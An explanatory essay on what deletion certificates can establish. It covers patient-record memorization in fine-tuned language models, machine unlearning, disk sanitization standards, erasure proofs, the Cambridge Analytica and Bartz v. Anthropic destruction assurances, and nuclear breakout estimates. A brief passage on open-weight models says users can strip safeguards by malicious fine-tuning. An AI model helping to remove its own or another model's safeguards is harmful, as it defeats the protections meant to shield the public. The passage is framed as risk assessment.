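# What a deletion certificate certifies: destroyed copies, lost capability or reduced information

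## What a deletion certificate says, and what there is to delete in a trained model

A deletion certificate is a named party's statement that a deletion has taken place, made to someone who will rely on it. Firms that shred paper and wipe disks routinely issue them. Customers and data-protection authorities now want similar assurances about AI models, which companies train on large collections of other people's data. The meaning of "delete" is much less clear for a model than for paper or a disk.

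A hospital might let a software company train a diagnostic model on its inpatient records, then ask the company to delete those records from the model when the contract ends. The company might reply that it has erased the files, that the model can no longer make the diagnoses it learned from the records, or that nobody who uses the model can find out anything about a patient from it. The hospital could accept any of these replies even if it had wanted one of the others.

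In a real case, we can measure what each reply refers to. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave a general-purpose language model extra training on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, which are the items a hospital could want erased. On 2,000 records kept out of training, the model's first suggested diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6% before the extra training. That gain is the ability the records supplied. Across 10,000 responses, the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations), which the researchers checked by hand against the patients' notes. They had deliberately left such details in the notes to see how much the model would reproduce. Removing them beforehand with software, the usual practice, would have helped only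 partly. In 200 outputs the team read closely, its detection software had missed 30 identifying details, and the readers found another 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, such as histories of substance use.

Each reply has its own certification target, which is the fact the certificate has to establish. A destruction claim is the claim that identified items, such as files, disks or weapons, no longer exist in usable form. A capability claim is the claim that a given actor, with given resources and time, can no longer perform a given task. A disclosure claim is the claim that someone who holds or queries released material can learn little about a protected fact from it. By these definitions, two of the company's replies are incomplete. "The model can no longer make the diagnoses" doesn't specify whether the actor is, for example, a doctor typing questions or an engineer who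 can retrain the model. "Nobody can find out anything" doesn't specify the protected fact or the material people will be able to hold or query.

### The parts of a certificate

*Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), published by the two main international standards bodies, provides a common vocabulary for statements of this type. The vocabulary was developed for certifying manufactured goods, but most of it also applies to deletion. It distinguishes the requirement, a stated need or expectation, from the object, which is what the requirement applies to. An object can be a product, a process, a body of data, an organisation or even another claim. In the hospital's case, the requirement might be "no usable copy remains", and the object might be one folder on a server, the folder and its backups, everything the company and its subcontractors hold, or the model. A company that has emptied the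 folder can truthfully certify that the folder meets the requirement, but a hospital that reads the certificate in a hurry could take it to cover the model. The range of objects that a statement covers is called the scope of attestation. If the company trained four versions of the model, the scope specifies how many of them the certificate covers.

Evidence can come from testing, inspection or an audit. Testing determines some characteristic of the object by a set procedure, and might give the hospital the answers to a batch of test prompts. Inspection examines the object, may rest on professional judgement, and might produce a report from someone who searched the servers. An audit gathers information and compares it with the requirement, and might involve a review of the company's erasure logs. ISO/IEC also distinguish verification, which confirms that a claim is truthful and suits claims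 about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. Erasing a folder is a past event, so a claim that it happened is suited to verification. Claims about what a person will be able to do with a model, or work out from it, are largely about the future, so evidence can usually show only that they are plausible.

In the standard, a company's statement about itself is a declaration. The term "certification" is reserved for a third party that is independent of the company and has no interest as a user. A user that runs its own checks, such as a hospital, is a second party. A consultant whom the company hires and controls still counts as the company. People commonly call all of these documents certificates, so the reader has to check who signed the document and whether that person examined anything or only repeated what an engineer said.

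Certificates also allow for some error, whether or not they state it, even for disks. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets the goal of making access to the data infeasible for a given level of effort. A wipe that prevents recovery with ordinary software may not prevent recovery in a laboratory. When the evidence comes from a sample of tests, the allowed error is a statistical margin, and omitting it from the certificate may lead the hospital to assume that it is zero.

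The last part is how long the statement stays true. A shredded file stays shredded, but whether somebody can perform a task may change as new tools go on sale, so a capability claim needs a date and probably a repeat test. The standard provides for this through surveillance, which means repeating the assessment to keep a statement valid, and through suspension and withdrawal when the requirement no longer holds. Withdrawal warns people who still rely on the certificate, but it doesn't help a patient whose details have already leaked.

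### Training data, weights and access

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers in the formula that determine how it behaves. To set them, a training program works through the training data, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After many such steps, the company saves the weights to a file. The model then runs from that file and no longer uses the training data, so the company can erase every record it trained on without customers noticing a difference.

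Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training from an existing model's weights, using a smaller, more specialised collection of data. The model in the Yale case began as Llama-3-Instruct-8B, a general model from Meta with 8 billion weights. If one hospital's records were the only fine-tuning data, the company could discard the tuned weights and return to the general model. Deletion is harder if the company pooled the records of twenty hospitals and one of them now wants to leave. Researchers call that hospital's records the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

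Machine unlearning refers to methods meant to make a trained model lose the effect of chosen training data or chosen knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the classic formulation. Training algorithm A applied to dataset D produces weights A(D). Given a forget set S, an unlearning algorithm starts from A(D) and tries to reach weights like those A would have produced from the rest of D, the retain set, with much less computation than retraining. Other methods under the same name only make certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods need the forget set while they run. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) argues that keeping this data adds to the risk for the people in it, but concedes that full removal is impossible with no information about the forget set. If the company destroys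 the hospital's files first so that it can certify their destruction promptly, it may lose the data it needs to change the model.

What people can do with a model depends on how they access it. The weights of a hosted model stay on the company's servers, and users send prompts and receive replies, sometimes with the model's output probabilities. The company can filter replies, log suspicious use, and quickly replace the model for every customer. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) note that most models trained on coded patient histories can be accessed only through prompts, and they designed their privacy tests for that kind of access.

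Someone who holds the weights can do more than a customer of the hosted service. They can run the model without a filter, read every number in it, and fine-tune it for their own purposes. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose weights anyone can download, stresses that developers cannot recall them after release and that users can get past the safeguards by fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to include malicious fine-tuning. A batch of test prompts may therefore be fair evidence of what customers of the hosted service can get from the model but poor evidence of what someone with the weights can get. If thousands of people have downloaded weights trained partly on the hospital's records, releasing a corrected version will not remove their copies.

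### Why no part of the model corresponds to one record

In a database, the hospital's request would be routine. Each patient has a row, an operator deletes it, and a second query confirms that it is gone. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, observe that a company can delete examples from its training dataset this way, but nobody can cleanly identify, target and delete a single training example in the model's weights. This is because each training step adjusts many weights at once, and the next step adjusts the same weights again from their new values. One patient's contribution is a slight shift spread across millions or billions of weights, combined with everyone else's, and its size and direction depend on what the model had already been trained on.

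A trained model is also too small to hold a complete copy of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, cite a model whose 8 billion weights take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text took up about 7 terabytes. To measure how much a model can store, they trained small ones on random strings, which contain no general pattern, so the models could predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. The comparison is rough because text compresses well, but compression could not close a gap that wide.

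A model can still store parts of some records word for word. Given 500 tokens of input, the fine-tuned Yale model reproduced runs of 30 consecutive tokens from its training notes at a rate of 28.17%. The rate was already 7.24% before fine-tuning, presumably because clinical notes are full of stock phrases, so a match alone is weak evidence of memorization. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a good model that should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and a sore knee because that patient had the disease in the training data, it discloses private information.

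To tell the two apart one has to compare models trained with a record and models trained without it. Triantafillou and colleagues use a score for this that the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman introduced. For record i, with contents x and correct label y,

mem(i) = Pr[model outputs y for x, trained with i] − Pr[model outputs y for x, trained without i].

One example is a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A model outputs "chair" for it only if that picture was in the training data, so the score is high. For a textbook case of pneumonia, the score may be close to zero, because a model trained without that record would still get it right from thousands of similar ones. On this account, the trace of a record is the difference between training with it and training without it, so an inspector can't find it by looking at one set of weights.

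Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, measured such traces by adding a randomly chosen label, A or B, to the end of each patient's history. Because the labels were random, a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The team trained a model of 49.5 million weights on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients, or about 217 weights per patient, for histories that averaged 1,269 tokens. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for patients outside it. A second model, which the team deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients, scored 1.000 on those patients. The trace of one patient can therefore range from barely measurable to complete, depending on how a company trains its model, and whoever issues a certificate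 cannot assume either.

The team also tested whether a model would reveal a real secret. They prompted a matching model, trained without the labels, with just enough of a history to single out one patient with a depression diagnosis, and counted how often the diagnosis appeared in the continuation. At the model's best stage of training, it appeared no more often for patients in the training data than for patients outside it, with a difference of −0.47 percentage points (95% interval −2.63 to +1.62). That is reassuring, but a certificate based on this test would have to allow for the diagnosis appearing up to about 1.6 percentage points more often for patients in the training data. It would also have to state that the prompts were short and that a diagnosis late in a long history could fall outside the generated text.

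A model's weights may not even determine what a deletion should change. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) considers a method that receives only the trained model and the forget set. Two different datasets can produce identical weights, and removing the same records from each can require very different results. For example, if "training" means keeping the largest number in a list, the lists (2, 9) and (8, 9) both give the model 9. After the 9 is deleted, the right model is 2 for the first list and 8 for the second, but the method can't work out from the 9 alone which list was used. To support deletion of this kind, a model has to carry extra information about its training data, which a hospital worried about privacy would not want. An inspector who receives the weights and the hospital's records, but not the other nineteen hospitals' data or any notes from the training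 run, may have the same problem.

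## Destroying copies: the claim that particular items are gone

Suppose the hospital asks the software company only to destroy its copies of the inpatient records. The company draws up a list (a folder on a server, two backups, an engineer's laptop), wipes everything on it and signs a certificate. The certificate is reliable only if the list includes every copy and the wipe works on every item.

The claim is that no copy of the records is still usable. The company can establish this by showing that the list it worked from includes every copy (the inventory condition) and that every item on the list is now unusable (the method condition). An engineer can test the method condition by examining the wiped disks, but this won't reveal a copy on a disk that nobody listed. Evidence about the inventory has to come from purchase records, logs of who copied what, interviews with staff, and searches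 of machines that supposedly never held the data.

If there are 50 copies and each wipe has a 99% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 are gone is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A tool that works 99.99% of the time raises that chance above 99%. But even a perfect tool doesn't help if a 51st copy is missing from the list of copies to wipe. Arms inspectors have the same problem when a state declares that it has eliminated its missiles or chemical weapons. They can watch the declared stock being destroyed, but they have to look for undeclared stock separately.

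### Clear, Purge and Destroy

Organisations constantly sell, return and scrap old computers, so there is plenty of guidance on the method condition. The main US reference is the second revision of NIST's sanitization guidelines, which Chandramouli and Hibbard published in September 2025 to replace the 2014 edition. Their July 2025 public draft sorts methods by the effort needed to recover the data afterwards, from typing at a keyboard with no special tools to the most advanced laboratory techniques.

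Clear, the weakest method, protects against simple recovery through the device's ordinary interface. An operator overwrites every storage location that a user can reach, or resets the device to its factory state if it doesn't allow rewriting. But users can't reach every location. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach only 900, and the drive's internal software may put user data anywhere in the full 1,024. Flash memory, used in USB sticks and solid-state drives, also spreads writing across its cells so that none wears out early. A new version of a file may therefore land in different cells and leave the old version intact. Some organisations used to overwrite hard drives in as many as 39 passes. The draft advises against this because the extra passes add very little protection.

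Purge makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the device reusable. It usually relies on commands built into the drive, which reach storage cells that a user can't, so the operator has to trust that the manufacturer implemented them properly. Degaussing, an older technique, scrambles magnetic storage with a strong magnetic field. It doesn't reliably erase flash memory, and existing degaussers may be too weak for some newer magnetic drives.

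Destroy meets the same laboratory standard and also leaves the device unable to store data. The physical techniques are disintegrating, incinerating, melting, pulverising and shredding. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against pulverising or shredding storage devices unless they hold only the least sensitive data, because some destructive techniques become ineffective as devices pack data more densely. Shooting a hole through a drive, which some organisations keep as an emergency procedure, may leave parts of it readable.

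A company that rents cloud storage can't use any of the physical techniques, because it can't get at the disks. Its only option may be cryptographic erase, a form of Purge. The storage system encrypts everything it holds, and an operator erases the data by destroying the encryption key. The encrypted data stays on the disk, but nobody can read it. With a 256-bit key, an attacker would have to search about 10^77 possible keys. Destroying the key takes moments, and it also makes any forgotten backup encrypted with the same key unreadable.

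Cryptographic erase also requires an inventory. The company has to account for every copy of the key, including any it left with an administrator for emergencies, and for every time somebody stored the data unencrypted. If an engineer once exported the hospital's records to a spreadsheet on a laptop, destroying the key leaves the spreadsheet readable.

### Verification, validation and the certificate of sanitization

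After a wipe, the guidelines call for two checks. Verification confirms that the operation completed, for instance from a drive's report that the erase command ran without error. Validation determines whether the sanitization was effective given how sensitive the data is. Chandramouli and Hibbard describe it as a main addition in the 2025 revision. (The ISO/IEC standard uses the same two words differently, for claims about the past and the future.) If an operator overwrites a solid-state drive and the software reports success, the operation passes verification but may still fail validation, because old records could remain in cells the software couldn't reach.

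The guidelines include a sample certificate of sanitization. In the 2014 edition, the recommended entries were the device's manufacturer, model and serial number, the type and source of the media, the sanitization method and tool, the verification method, the device's next destination, and the names, dates and signatures of the people responsible. An optional entry covered whether anyone had backed up the data, and where. A hospital that receives a completed form for one disk may therefore learn nothing about other copies of the disk's data.

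Chandramouli and Hibbard assume in their draft that an organisation has correctly identified where its information is. They call this step critical but place it outside the document's scope. They warn that without it, the organisation will probably lose control of some media holding sensitive data. A company can therefore follow the guidelines exactly and still have no evidence for the inventory condition.

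### What researchers found on erased drives

Even the method condition often fails in practice. James Conacher, Karen Renaud and Jacques Ophoff bought 100 used USB sticks online for *Caveat Venditor, Used USB Drive Owner* (2020). All but two looked empty when plugged in, but the researchers recovered about 75,000 files with publicly available tools. They could retrieve every file from 42 sticks and partial files from another 26. Only 32 had been wiped properly. Ordinary deletion typically removes a file's entry from the index but leaves its contents in place until new data overwrites them.

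In *Remembrance of Data Passed* (2003), Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat reported that only 12 of 129 working second-hand hard drives, or 9%, had been completely overwritten. The higher share in 2020 may not mean that people have become more careful, since the two teams bought different devices from different sellers. Neither figure covers firms that wipe disks professionally and issue certificates.

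A third study, *Reliably Erasing Data from Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (2011), comes closer to testing what a certificate would rely on. Michael Wei, Laura Grupp and colleagues wrote recognisable patterns to drives, erased them, and then read the memory chips directly, bypassing the drives' software. Eight of the 12 drives supported a built-in erase command. One of the eight encrypted its contents, so the team couldn't check the result. Of the remaining seven, four erased reliably. One of the failures reported success with all its data intact, so an operator who relied on that report would have certified an erasure that never happened. The team also tried overwriting single files on solid-state drives, and between 4% and 75% of the contents survived. Those drives are now about 15 years old and failure rates may well have improved, but a drive's report that it has erased its data is still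 weak evidence unless somebody has tested that model independently.

### Proofs of secure erasure

A proof of secure erasure is a way to check that a device has erased its data without trusting the device's own report. The device has to fill its whole memory with new data, which leaves no room for the old. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik introduced the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for small devices such as sensors that might contain malicious software.

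In the simplest version, a verifier sends the device a string of n random bits, where n is the size of the device's entire writable memory. The device stores the string and then sends it back. Suppose the device tries to cheat by keeping s bits of old data. It has only n − s bits left for the string, so by the time it has to answer, its memory can be in at most 2^(n−s) different states. Each state leads to one answer. The device can therefore answer correctly for at most 2^(n−s) of the 2^n possible strings, and its chance of passing is at most

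2^(n−s) / 2^n = 2^(−s).

A device that keeps 10 bits passes about once in a thousand attempts, and one that keeps a 128-bit patient identifier has practically no chance of passing.

Sending the whole string back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik have the device return a short checksum that depends on both the string and a secret key. The verifier sends the key after the string because a device that already had the key could compute the checksum as the string arrived, discard the string and keep the old data.

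The proof depends on the verifier knowing n. If the verifier believed the drive in the NIST example held 900 gigabytes, the device could store a random string of that size and still keep up to 124 gigabytes of old data. The device must also get no outside help, because an accomplice on the network could store the string for it. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with Relaxed Isolation Requirements* (Sergiu Bursuc, Reynaldo Gil-Pons and colleagues, 2024) presents protocols that tolerate an accomplice as long as communication with it is slow enough for the verifier to notice the delay.

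Even a perfect proof covers only the memory that takes part in it. Suppose two identical devices hold the hospital's records, and the owner of one has already copied its contents to another disk. Both devices then follow the protocol honestly. Every message the verifier receives is equally likely in the two cases, so the verifier can't tell which owner has the extra copy. A proof of secure erasure can come close to settling the method condition for one device, but it provides no evidence about the inventory.

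### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's dealings with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica illustrate the risk of accepting signed assurances instead of an inventory. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, ran a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 270,000 people installed the app, which also collected data about their friends. Facebook later estimated that the data collection affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica's parent company and to Eunoia Technologies, a firm run by Christopher Wylie, who had worked for Cambridge Analytica.

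After *The Guardian* reported on the data in December 2015, Facebook demanded its deletion and collected written assurances from the people and companies it knew had received it. Wylie later told the newspaper that Facebook's letter had only required him to tick a box, sign the form and send it back. In March 2018 *The New York Times* reported that its journalists had seen a set of the raw data, and that a former employee had recently seen hundreds of gigabytes of it on Cambridge Analytica's servers, according to the employee. Cambridge Analytica maintained that it had deleted everything. The following month Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the US Senate that once Cambridge Analytica had given its assurance, "we considered it a closed case", and called that a mistake.

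Facebook knew what Kogan's app had been able to collect, but not how many copies the recipients had made or who else had them. If one recipient had forwarded a file to a colleague, that recipient could have deleted their own copy and signed honestly while the colleague still had the file. A forensic audit in 2016 could have searched the known recipients' servers for copies, but it would have been much less useful for finding recipients nobody had named. The parties that signed also stood to lose if they admitted to keeping the data.

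### The destruction clause in Bartz v. Anthropic

The copyright settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* also relies on a written assurance. Authors sued the AI company Anthropic over books it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror, and the parties settled for $1.5 billion. Section 2.2 of the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the original files it downloaded from these libraries and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies" (torrenting means downloading a file in pieces from other users). It expressly exempts scanned copies of the works and anything copied from the scans. Anthropic must finish within 30 days of final judgment and send written certification to the lawyers who represent the authors and publishers.

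The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), dated July 20, 2026, also entered final judgment, so the deadline was August 19. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed that August, two of them over lawyers' fees, but Section 2.2 counts from the judgment and doesn't allow for a delay during appeals. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic has served the certification. The agreement doesn't require anyone to publish it, and in late November the home page of the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website covered the approval and payments but not the destruction.

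The clause defines the items by where they came from, regardless of what they contain. Anthropic might hold two identical text files of the same novel, one extracted from a LibGen download and the other from a scan of a printed copy. It would have to destroy the first but could keep the second. Searching for the novel's text would find both files without showing which came from LibGen. To meet the inventory condition, Anthropic needs reliable records of each file's origin, and an inspector would need to see those records as well as the files. If an engineer merged the two collections and discarded the labels, Anthropic might be unable to draw up the list correctly.

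Defining items by origin also means that many items must be destroyed. The settlement pays for 482,460 listed works, but the destruction clause isn't limited to them. According to the court's earlier *Order on Class Certification*, Anthropic torrented at least two million copies from PiLiMi alone. The clause also covers later copies, however many steps removed from the original file, so it would include text that somebody extracted from a pirated file, cleaned up and saved under a new name.

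It is less clear how far the clause reaches. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks AI copyright cases, summarises a filing Anthropic made in another author's lawsuit on August 19, the day of the deadline. In the filing, Anthropic says it still uses LibGen text as reference data in a filter that blocks outputs matching existing text. If the filter contains the text itself, the clause would seem to cover it. If it contains only short codes computed from the text, lawyers could argue either way. The filing doesn't establish a breach, since Anthropic may have had a legal duty to keep the material or may have replaced it later that day.

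The same filing describes research training runs on the pirated books between 2021 and late 2022. Anthropic says it halted a run in October 2022, removed the LibGen and PiLiMi data and started again, at a cost of about $5 million. The resulting model became Claude 1. The settlement agreement likewise states that the two datasets were never in the training data of any commercially released language model. That statement doesn't cover what happened to the weights from the research runs, and section 2.2 doesn't mention them. Regulators in other cases have ordered companies to delete whole models, but the court rejected a class member's request for such deletion as beyond the scope of this settlement.

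Some copies may also be outside Anthropic's control. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Anthropic to give music publishers the text and metadata* (2026), a judge in a separate lawsuit ordered the company in September 2025 to give the text of both datasets to the publishers suing it. Anthropic can't delete copies held by the publishers' lawyers, so a certificate limited to its own systems could be accurate while those copies still existed.

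Section 2.2 is also subject to any legal duty to preserve evidence. Authors who left the settlement are suing Anthropic separately, and PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026) reports that the parties have until June 14, 2027 to mediate. Companies generally have to keep evidence relevant to a pending lawsuit, so Anthropic may have to keep some files it would otherwise destroy. Class counsel would need the certificate to list what Anthropic has kept, where it is and when the duty to keep it ends, but the clause doesn't require this.

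The clause also does not specify a destruction method or an independent check, so in ISO/IEC terms the certification is only a declaration. The court has kept jurisdiction to enforce the settlement, which gives Anthropic a reason to be accurate. But class counsel would need grounds to suspect that a copy had survived before asking the court to enforce the settlement, and section 2.2 gives them no right to inspect Anthropic's servers.

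## Eliminating capability: the claim that an actor can no longer do something

The hospital may care less about the company's files than about what the company can still do. It may want assurance that the company can no longer sell a diagnostic model as good as the one it trained on the inpatient records. Destroying the records won't provide this if the company keeps the model. Destroying the model too might not be enough if engineers could build an equally good one from public data.

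A complete capability claim specifies an actor, a task, the resources available and a time limit. For example, the claim might be that the company, with public data and its present staff, cannot build a model within a year that matches the Yale model's score of 54.8% on first diagnoses. Changing one of these parameters can make the claim false. A competitor with its own patient records might need only a month.

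If T is the shortest time in which the actor could complete the task with those resources, the claim is that

T(actor, task, resources) > t,

where t is the period the certificate covers. Few of the things that institutions want to prevent are physically impossible, so "cannot" nearly always means "not within this time at this cost". The claim is therefore a matter of degree. A company that needs five months to rebuild the model and a company that needs five years might both sign a form stating that they can't make it.

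Last year's certificate could also become false without anyone cheating. If Meta released a new general model that scored 55% without using any hospital's records, the company could download it the same day.

Evidence of lost capability is hard to get because people often don't do things they could do. If the company hasn't rebuilt the model after a year, it may not have tried. An assessor therefore has to estimate T from what the actor has and knows. Governments have made such estimates for nuclear weapons for decades.

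### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one nuclear bomb. Analysts often set that amount at 25 kilograms, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Estimates depend mainly on the size of the country's uranium stockpile, how enriched it already is, and the number and quality of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium.

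Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 7 atoms of it in every 1,000, power reactors typically use uranium below 5%, and weapons use about 90%. Starting from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, a plant has to remove about 965 of the other atoms to reach 20%, then about 23 more to reach 60% and another 4 to reach 90%. This is why enriching uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment effort needed for a bomb.

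Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. To turn F kilograms of uranium at concentration f into P kilograms at p, leaving W kilograms of waste at w, a plant needs

P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f) units, where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

For 25 kilograms at 90%, this comes to about 4,800 units if the plant starts from natural uranium and leaves waste at 0.3%. If it starts from 60% uranium and leaves waste at 20%, it needs about 56 units and 44 kilograms of starting material. The 2015 nuclear deal allowed Iran to enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, which each produce roughly 0.9 units a year, or about 4,550 in total. They would take a little over a year to make one bomb's worth from natural uranium, but less than five days from 60% uranium, plus the time to rearrange the machines. A limit on centrifuges therefore achieves little without a limit on the stockpile.

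Before an interim agreement in 2013, analysts put Iran's breakout time at about two to three months, when it had about 200 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 20% and was running more than 10,000 first-generation centrifuges. The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also limited the stockpile to 300 kilograms of gas enriched to 3.67%. The Obama administration estimated that these limits together would keep breakout time at about 12 months for a decade. Jon Wolfsthal, who had worked on the National Security Council, later wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response, which means the negotiators chose t based on how long other countries would need to act.

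*Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, notes that even with full compliance, breakout time would have started to fall after January 2026, when the deal's limits were to begin expiring. It actually fell much sooner. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019, and by June 2020 estimates ranged from three to six months. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the figure at "probably less than one week". State Department officials thought that even a return to the deal's limits would not have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges.

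Breakout time covers only enriching the uranium. To make a weapon, Iran would also have to turn the uranium gas into metal, shape a core, and build explosives that compress it evenly. In 2015 US intelligence agencies thought these steps would take a year. Iran could work on them while it enriched uranium, so the total was also about a year. By spring 2022 breakout time had fallen roughly fiftyfold, to as little as a week, but a State Department official still estimated about a year for the other steps, so the estimated time to a weapon had barely changed.

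The 12-month figure was also based on the assumption that Iran would use its declared plants, although the US government had long thought it more likely to use secret ones. T is the shortest time by any route, so a calculation for the declared route can only match or overstate it. Analysts partly offset this possible overstatement by making worst-case assumptions about how well the declared centrifuges would run. To rule out a faster secret route, inspectors have to look for undeclared centrifuges and uranium, which is the same inventory problem that affects destruction claims.

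### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Satellite images showed wrecked buildings at Natanz and Isfahan and holes above the underground halls at Fordow. But officials' estimates of the setback ranged from months to many years (Davenport, 2025, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*).

| Source of the estimate | What it covered | Estimate |
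|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Setback to the nuclear programme | "Maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Time to resume enrichment | A "matter of months" |
| Pentagon, on July 2 | Setback to the nuclear programme | One to two years |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | Time to rebuild the three bombed sites | "Years" |
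| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | Setback to building nuclear weapons | "Many years" |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they refer to different tasks. Iran might need years to rebuild Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, as Gabbard said, but only months to start enriching uranium in a new building, as Grossi said. Estimates made before the strikes also referred to different tasks. According to *Disruption or Dismantlement*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, US agencies estimated that Iran would need at least three months to assemble a weapon it could deliver, while Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, estimated 15 days for a crude device.

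Other differences were about the facts, above all whether Iran could still reach its enriched uranium. CSIS estimated breakout time for two cases. If Iran had access to the whole stockpile and to centrifuges stored elsewhere, it might install nine sets of advanced machines in about six weeks and then enrich enough uranium for one bomb in 5 to 10 days. Allowing for uncertainty, CSIS put breakout time in this case at one to three months. If the uranium enriched to 20% and 60% was destroyed or buried, Iran would have to start again from uranium enriched to 2–5%, and breakout would take at least 6 to 12 months. Both cases assume that Iran had thousands of undeclared centrifuges. Nobody outside Iran could check this, because the IAEA had been unable to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021.

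Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, argued that the location of Iran's uranium didn't matter because the strikes had destroyed the plant that turned it into metal. This kind of argument is reasonable, because removing one necessary step is enough to stop a weapon. But that step is missing only until Iran builds another plant, and we can't tell much about how long that would take from the loss of a building.

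US intelligence agencies have since estimated a smaller setback than the White House claimed. In May 2026, Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* reported their estimates that Iran had needed three to six months to build a complete weapon before the June 2025 strikes, and about nine months to a year afterwards. Two months of a second war, which began on February 28, 2026, did not change the estimate, largely because US forces had concentrated on conventional military targets. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the programme, said Iran still had all its nuclear material as far as anyone knew.

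Most of that material is gas in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). The IAEA estimates that Iran has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. That is enough for ten bombs at 44 kilograms each. Iranian staff could move it without large vehicles if they could get into the tunnels. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe that Iran can still reach the part stored at Isfahan.

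By November 2026 IAEA inspectors had still not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Their only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agency also didn't know the location of another enrichment plant that Iran had declared the day before the 2025 attacks began, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Gabbard had testified in March that Iran was not enriching uranium, but that doesn't show how quickly it could start again. Inspectors in South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Syria also had to judge both what each state had destroyed and what it could still make.

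### Tacit knowledge and the uninvention of nuclear weapons

Israel also killed more than a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed a version of this idea in 1995, in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons, contrary to the common view that it can't.

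*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes definitions of two kinds of knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge has not been written down, and perhaps cannot be, so a person usually has to learn it by working with somebody who has it. A bread recipe is explicit knowledge, while knowing from the feel of the dough when to stop kneading is largely tacit.

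MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed designers at the US weapons laboratories, who said their work depended heavily on judgement. Computer programs only approximated what happens in a nuclear explosion, so designers had to decide which discrepancies between a calculation and a test mattered. New designers acquired this judgement over years, by working with experienced colleagues and seeing their own predictions succeed or fail in tests. If design work stopped and the experienced people retired without successors, the judgement would be lost. A later generation would still have the documents but would have to reinvent some of what the first designers knew. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought that a ban on nuclear testing could start this process even if countries kept their weapons.

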